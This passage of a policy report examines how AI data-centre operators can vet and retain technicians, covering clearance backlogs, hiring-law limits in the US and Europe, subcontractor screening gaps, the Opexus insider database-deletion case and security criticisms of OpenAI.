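Export rules treat permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum much like citizens, because they define a foreign person partly by reference to the people whom § 1324b protects. Employers often wrongly assume that the rules let them hire only citizens. Honda Aircraft made this mistake in at least 25 job advertisements and agreed in 2019 to pay a civil penalty of $44,626. General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in 2023, after the Justice Department found that it had combined its export checks with its checks on the right to work and demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents. A site can still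 ask about export status, but it should do so separately from right-to-work checks and ask everyone the same questions.

The Justice Department doesn't always pursue such cases to the end. It sued SpaceX in 2023 for allegedly discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying, then dropped the case in February 2025. A later administration could be stricter, and workers can bring their own complaints.

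Discrimination by country of origin is a separate risk. An employer that accepted Indian visa holders but refused Chinese ones might break the federal ban on national-origin discrimination, unless a national security requirement applied to the job. Refusing an American because she was born in China would be riskier still. Even a rule that applicants must have a history the employer can check could attract a lawsuit if it mostly kept out people from a few countries, so the employer would need to show that it applied the rule to everyone and that the job justified it.

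Much of this law deals with hiring and dismissal, so it leaves more room for decisions about a single visit. Suppose the only engineer available to replace a failed accelerator board is a Taiwanese citizen on a short business trip. The cloud provider can clear all data from the server and let him repair it under escort. It wouldn't be exporting the weights, because he would learn nothing about them.

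## Can a commercial workforce meet these requirements?

Whatever its rule on nationality, a site has to find people who can repair chillers and servers, get them through the checks and persuade them to stay. Nuclear operators and defence contractors built such a workforce over decades, while AI data centre operators are trying to do it in a few years, in an industry that was already short of staff.

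### How long a clearance takes in 2026

A new Top Secret clearance for a company's employee now takes an average of 243 days, and a Secret clearance takes 197. ClearanceJobs reports that DCSA, the agency that clears contractors' staff, gave these figures to the government's advisory committee on industrial security. The longest stage is the wait for a decision after the investigation. In an average Secret case, the paperwork takes 21 days, the investigation 59, and the decision 117.

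Waits may not have grown as much as these numbers suggest. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the first quarter of the fiscal year, but those figures covered only the fastest 90% of cases, while the new ones cover all cases. Government-wide figures also differ, and officials sometimes revise them. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, a recruiter's blog post, found that two successive official reports gave different Secret waits for the same quarter, first 104 days and then 92, without mentioning the change. A data-centre operator should plan on the industry averages, since its technicians would join the industry queue.

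DCSA's backlog of investigations grew from 98,000 cases in January to more than 152,000 in the spring quarter of 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the vetting reforms. Requests from the military and other agencies surged. Continuous vetting also added to the load, as alerts that needed an investigator tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter. GAO, Congress's auditor, has found that agencies missed their time goals for nearly every stage of the process, and that waits for Top Secret clearances lengthened between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

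An employer can avoid most of this by hiring someone who already holds a clearance. Within the Defense Department, DCSA takes about two days to accept a person's earlier vetting. However, companies told the agency that an unresolved alert can stop a cleared worker from moving to a new contract, and that nobody can tell them when it will be resolved.

The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of the workers the government vets start work before the final decision, on a preliminary determination based on fingerprints, clean forms and a few quick checks. Only about half of agencies supplied data for this estimate, which includes many jobs far less sensitive than maintaining secret servers. By the end of fiscal year 2028, the council wants most preliminary decisions to take no more than 45 days for the highest-risk posts and 25 days for the next tier.

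### Electricians are already scarce

*Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), conducted in April and May, asked data-centre operators about staffing. Of the 607 who answered, 53% had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier. A third struggled to keep staff. Competitors had hired people away from 28% of operators, and 10% had lost people to other industries.

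The shortage affects the trades that a secure site most needs to vet. Operators reported skills gaps most often in electrical work and junior operations (38% each), and 34% reported one in mechanical work. The electrical figure has risen by 13 percentage points since 2023. Donnellan and colleagues link the rise to the construction of very large data centres, which need huge amounts of electrical equipment and people to run it.

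Uptime Institute's *UI Staffing Survey 2025* (2025) found that staff shortages and turnover have historically been worse at colocation companies, which rent space to several customers, than at businesses that run their own data centres. This was still true in 2025, although colocation companies offered more mentoring and shorter shifts. AI developers rent much of their data centre space, so the people who work in the plant rooms are often employed by the companies that find it hardest to keep staff.

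In the same year, 57% of respondents named junior and mid-level operations staff among the jobs with the highest turnover, according to the Uptime Institute. All these surveys count operators who have a problem, not resignations or empty posts, so their percentages can't be used as turnover or vacancy rates.

Vetting can make recruitment harder still. *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of government vetting, concludes that confusing and slow procedures can discourage qualified applicants. The study drew on interviews and meetings with industry, so it can't show how many applicants give up. An electrician with several job offers is probably less willing to put up with such procedures than someone who has long wanted to work for an intelligence agency.

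### Forty people in the queue

A standard result in queueing theory, known as Little's law, gives the average number of people waiting:

People waiting = hires per year × waiting time in years

Suppose, for illustration, that a site has 200 posts that need a clearance, 30% of the staff leave each year, and a clearance takes 240 days. The site has to hire 60 people a year, so about 39 people (60 × 240 ÷ 365), almost a fifth of the workforce, are waiting for a clearance at any time.

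If the people who are waiting work in protected areas, they need supervision:

Escorts needed = people waiting × share of the shift spent in protected areas ÷ people each escort can watch

The table assumes that escorted staff spend half their shift in protected areas and that their escorts work the same shifts. It keeps the invented figures for posts and turnover but uses current waiting times.

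| Waiting time | People waiting | Escorts, if each watches one person | Escorts, if each watches four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 days (illustrative) | 39 | 20 | 5 |
| 243 days (current Top Secret average) | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| 197 days (current Secret average) | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| 45 days (target for preliminary decisions in the riskiest posts) | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 days (assumed private check) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

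If clearances took as long as the current Top Secret average, one in eight of the 160 cleared staff would spend their time supervising new colleagues who were waiting for clearance, in addition to escorting outside engineers during repairs. A preliminary decision within 45 days would remove most of the need to supervise new colleagues. Halving turnover to 15% would also halve the number of staff waiting for clearance.

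The formula applies to a site that has been running for years. A new site has a much longer queue because nearly all 200 people start waiting at once. Refusals also add to the queue. If officials refuse one applicant in ten, the site has to put forward about 67 people a year to fill 60 posts, and about 44 are waiting at any time.

An employer could avoid escorting new staff by applying for their clearance early and letting them wait elsewhere. But few good technicians will wait eight months for a job when a competitor can start them right away.

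### What an American employer may ask

Private checks are much quicker than a clearance, but employment law limits what they can cover. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that buys a background report needs the applicant's written permission. If it plans to reject her because of the report, it must first send her a copy so she can challenge mistakes. The screening firm generally can't report arrests or unpaid debts more than seven years old, unless the job pays at least $75,000 a year. Federal law sets no time limit on reporting convictions, though some states do.

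About a dozen states restrict credit checks for jobs. California allows them for some jobs, including those with access to trade secrets. That exception probably covers a technician who opens servers holding model weights, but not a plumber who works in the pump room. A California employer may therefore be unable to run a credit check on the plumber, even though the plumber could shut down the site.

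Fair-chance laws restrict questions about criminal records. In California, most employers can't ask about convictions until they have made a conditional offer. They must then consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves, and give the applicant at least five business days to respond before making a rejection final. A federal law similarly delays the question for many jobs on government contracts. Under these laws, a site can still refuse to hire someone convicted of theft to look after spare accelerators, but a blanket ban on everyone with a record is legally risky. Such a ban can also be risky under federal discrimination law.

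The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from asking staff or applicants to take a lie-detector test. An employer investigating a theft can ask someone it reasonably suspects to take one, but can't dismiss that person on the result alone. The act also lets some security companies test applicants who will guard proprietary information or certain critical facilities. A security company might therefore be able to test a new data-centre guard, even though the cloud provider couldn't test the technicians who work inside. A site loses little by not using polygraphs, because many loyal people fail them.

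Psychological tests like the ones nuclear plants use are harder to replace. A test that can diagnose a mental disorder counts as a medical examination under the Americans with Disabilities Act. An employer can give one after making a job offer if it tests everyone entering the same kind of job, but needs a job-related reason to test existing staff.

American employers have much more freedom to monitor work. They can usually log what staff do on company computers and film them in a data hall, though New York requires written notice of electronic monitoring and Illinois requires written consent before a private company collects fingerprints. Employers have less control over what people do after they leave. California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop former employees from joining a competitor, so a developer in San Francisco could hold a custodian of model weights to a promise of secrecy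 but generally couldn't keep her from working for a rival.

### Europe's stricter rules

European law requires an employer to have a legal basis for collecting information about its staff. Consent rarely provides one, because regulators doubt that someone who needs the job can freely refuse. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also lets a private employer handle criminal records only where EU or national law authorises it. An American developer would therefore need to check its standard disclosure form against these rules before sending it to technicians in Frankfurt.

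The EU has begun to require some vetting of data-centre staff. Its 2024 cybersecurity rules for cloud and data-centre companies call for background checks, as far as feasible, on employees and direct suppliers whose roles need them, but leave it to national law to decide what the checks cover. A separate directive on critical infrastructure lets operators request checks through the authorities, but those provisions don't automatically apply to data centres.

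Employers also need to justify monitoring their staff. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages, because the Romanian courts hadn't properly considered whether the company had warned him or could have used a less intrusive method. That year, Germany's Federal Labour Court rejected evidence from software that secretly recorded an employee's keystrokes, because the employer had no concrete suspicion of a serious breach.

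In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them. A company that has one needs the council's agreement before it introduces staff questionnaires or technology that can monitor employees' behaviour. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. In a data centre, the monitoring rule could cover door logs, cameras and software that looks for insider threats. Negotiations may delay a system by months, but the agreement can also make staff more willing to report concerns, because it normally settles who may read the logs and what they can use them for.

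### Which limits the government can lift

Governments can remove some of these obstacles with a statute, and others with a contract.

| Limit | What can lift it |
|---|---|
| American fair-chance laws on when to ask about convictions | Often a law that requires the check; for federal contract work, also a job that needs access to classified information |
| State limits on credit checks | Often a law that requires the check, or a state exception such as California's for trade secrets |
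| The federal ban on private polygraphs | Certain national security contracts, under which the government gives the test |
| Private employers' lack of access to FBI fingerprint records | A federal or state statute |
| California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements | Mainly a change in the law |
| GDPR limits on criminal records | EU or national law |
| A German works council's say over monitoring | A statute, to the extent that it dictates the monitoring |

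A contract between two companies generally does not lift the legal limits on vetting employees. If a developer's lease requires its landlord to run credit checks on every employee, the landlord still has to obey the state's credit-check law. The law on citizenship discrimination distinguishes between government and private contracts. An American government contract does not lift the legal limits on vetting staff in Frankfurt.

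A statute that listed the sensitive posts and the checks for each would solve more problems than extra contractual duties could. It would also protect employers who now have to guess whether a court will accept their reasons for looking into someone's debts.

### Down the chain of subcontractors

A developer may write strict vetting into its contract with a cloud provider. The provider passes the requirement to its landlord, who passes it to a cooling company, which hires two technicians from an agency for the weekend. By then, the required background investigation with references may have been reduced to an online records search.

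A small loss at each stage adds up. Suppose each of these four contracts passes the full check on to 90% of the people it should cover:

Share of people who receive the full check = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

The 90% figure is invented, but it shows how a third of the agency's technicians could miss the check even if no single company is especially careless.

The developer may not notice, because it rarely sees the screening results. Privacy law discourages companies from passing a worker's full report up the chain, so the developer usually gets a statement that the worker passed. It doesn't learn which counties the screening firm searched or whether anyone called the worker's last employer. The EU's requirement mentions direct suppliers, which leaves oversight of the agency at the far end of the chain to the companies in between.

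A shorter subcontracting chain is the surest remedy. If the cloud provider employs its own cooling technicians, it can run one check and see the results itself. Where that is impractical, the site can refuse entry to anyone not already on its own list, audit a few files from each subcontractor, and forbid agencies from sending last-minute substitutes.

### The twins at Opexus

Vetting can fail badly even without a long chain. Opexus, a company in Washington, provided software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. It employed the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who had pleaded guilty in 2015 to wire fraud and computer hacking conspiracies. CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins* reports that they committed those crimes while they were contractors for federal agencies. Information Age's *Double trouble* adds that Sohaib once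 broke a device for intercepting wireless traffic while trying to install it inside a wall at a State Department building. Muneeb received 39 months in prison and Sohaib received two years.

Opexus hired one brother in 2023 and the other in 2024, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to OPEXUS on Cyber Breach*. The company said it had run background checks on both, but it missed two federal convictions. It missed them despite holding a FedRAMP certification, which requires contractors to have a screening policy, according to the committee's *Chair Cassidy Seeks Answers on OPEXUS Cyber Breach, Calls for More Safeguards*.

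Opexus has since extended its standard check to ten years, according to SC Media. A ten-year check would have covered the twins' 2015 pleas when Opexus hired them, but the same check run in late 2026 would miss them. Searching the national index of federal court cases would be better and costs very little. Typing the brothers' names into a search engine would probably have worked too. Fair-chance laws would have allowed Opexus to ask about convictions after making an offer, and to reject convicted hackers for a job with access to government databases.

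On 1 February 2025, Muneeb asked his brother Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Sohaib found it in the commission's database, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. The company then discovered Sohaib's conviction and dismissed both brothers in a video call on 18 February.

The brothers' employer disabled Sohaib's account during the call in which it fired them, but left Muneeb's working, and Muneeb issued commands for 56 minutes. Sims, in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*, reports that within six minutes Muneeb was locking out other users and deleting data. *Virginia twins arrested for conspiring to destroy government databases* (2025), citing an outside investigation, says that he deleted more than 30 databases before the call ended. The brothers destroyed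 about 96 in total. Muneeb also took 1,805 of the commission's files and tax information about more than 450 people.

Muneeb pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud on 15 April 2026, but has since written to the court from prison asking to withdraw his plea. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of password trafficking, illegally possessing a firearm and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. He faces up to 21 years in prison. His sentencing was originally due on 9 September. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* lists a sentencing hearing in the case for 16 December 2026.

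### Access that outlasts the job

Opexus knew that it was dismissing the twins, but a data centre may not know that a chiller engineer has left his firm, because the firm has no particular reason to tell the site. His badge may still open the plant room, and his remote account may still work.

Little's law also applies here. If 60 people leave each year and managers remove old accounts in a monthly review, an account stays active for an average of 15 days after its owner leaves. That leaves two or three former employees with working access at any time. With quarterly reviews, the number would be seven or eight. These figures cover only the site's own 200 posts, and its subcontractors' staff would add more.

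Giving visiting engineers access that expires, as Amazon and Microsoft do, largely solves the problem of removing their access when they leave, if the expiry covers remote accounts as well as badges. For permanent staff, the site can link door and computer access to the payroll system and shut off both kinds of access before a dismissal meeting begins. Someone also has to collect keys and change shared passwords, including those for the small processors used to control servers remotely.

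In the United States, an employer must send an employee a copy of a damaging background report before dismissing her because of it. This lets her correct mistakes, but it also gives a dishonest employee several days' notice. To protect itself without penalising an honest employee, the site can suspend her access on full pay when it sends the report.

### Speed before security at OpenAI

A company can have all these controls on paper and still let people bypass controls that slow the work. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had warned the company's leaders and board about weak security, in some cases before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with rivals than about security. In the account carried by The Indian Express, they said anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many unrelated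 projects, because most of the code sat in one shared repository. Three people also said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools.

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, made a similar criticism publicly. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories, that the shared repository doesn't contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Reuters also reported that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026, though only one source gave that figure. After Reuters asked for comment, the company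 announced another internal "security sprint".

Most of the critics are anonymous, and some of their complaints are several years old, but OpenAI's reply mostly describes its current practices and doesn't contradict their accounts of the past. Outsiders have also gained access to company systems. In July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared repository. Another start-up, Cathedral Systems, said in October that it had entered Anthropic's systems and read internal discussions of sensitive model details. Anthropic described the data only as business contacts and basic account records.

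None of this concerns electricians or server technicians directly, but a company that gives its researchers broad access to avoid delays may well do the same for an engineer who can restart a stalled cluster. Moving a quarter of the engineers to security for a few months will fix software faults, but it won't help much if managers keep approving exceptions afterwards.

### What money can buy

A leading developer could solve many of these problems cheaply. If it raised the pay of all 200 staff by $30,000 a year and employed 20 extra escorts at $150,000 each, it would spend an extra $9 million a year. That is 0.3% of the value of the site's accelerators, assuming it has 100,000 of them at $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total. These prices are guesses, but even if they are wrong by a factor of three, the extra staffing would still be a small part of the site's costs.

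Higher pay would probably reduce turnover, which would shorten the queue for clearances and cut the number of escorts. Operators can also pay for fuller background searches, permanent staff instead of agency workers, and a few more technicians than the site strictly needs.

Higher pay can't quickly produce more electricians for the industry as a whole. An American apprenticeship typically takes four or five years, and until more people finish one, a site that pays more mostly takes staff from its competitors. Government help could matter. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance among their security priorities, partly because some measures cost more than a single company can justify. Training technicians who may soon leave for a rival seems to be one such measure.

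A developer also can't buy priority at DCSA, a search of intelligence files or an exemption from employment law. Only officials and legislators can change that. Until they do, a commercial site has to rely on private checks for most of its staff and compensate with escorts, short-lived access and machines that hold no model weights during repairs.

Part of the harm from waiting for a vetted engineer is financial. If an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, a server with eight of them loses $576 in a day, so a day's wait is cheap. If the same fault stops all 100,000 accelerators, each hour costs $300,000. Spare servers and duplicate cooling equipment can prevent most faults from becoming that expensive. When a fault does, managers must still be willing to accept the loss while a guard finishes checking the engineer's name.
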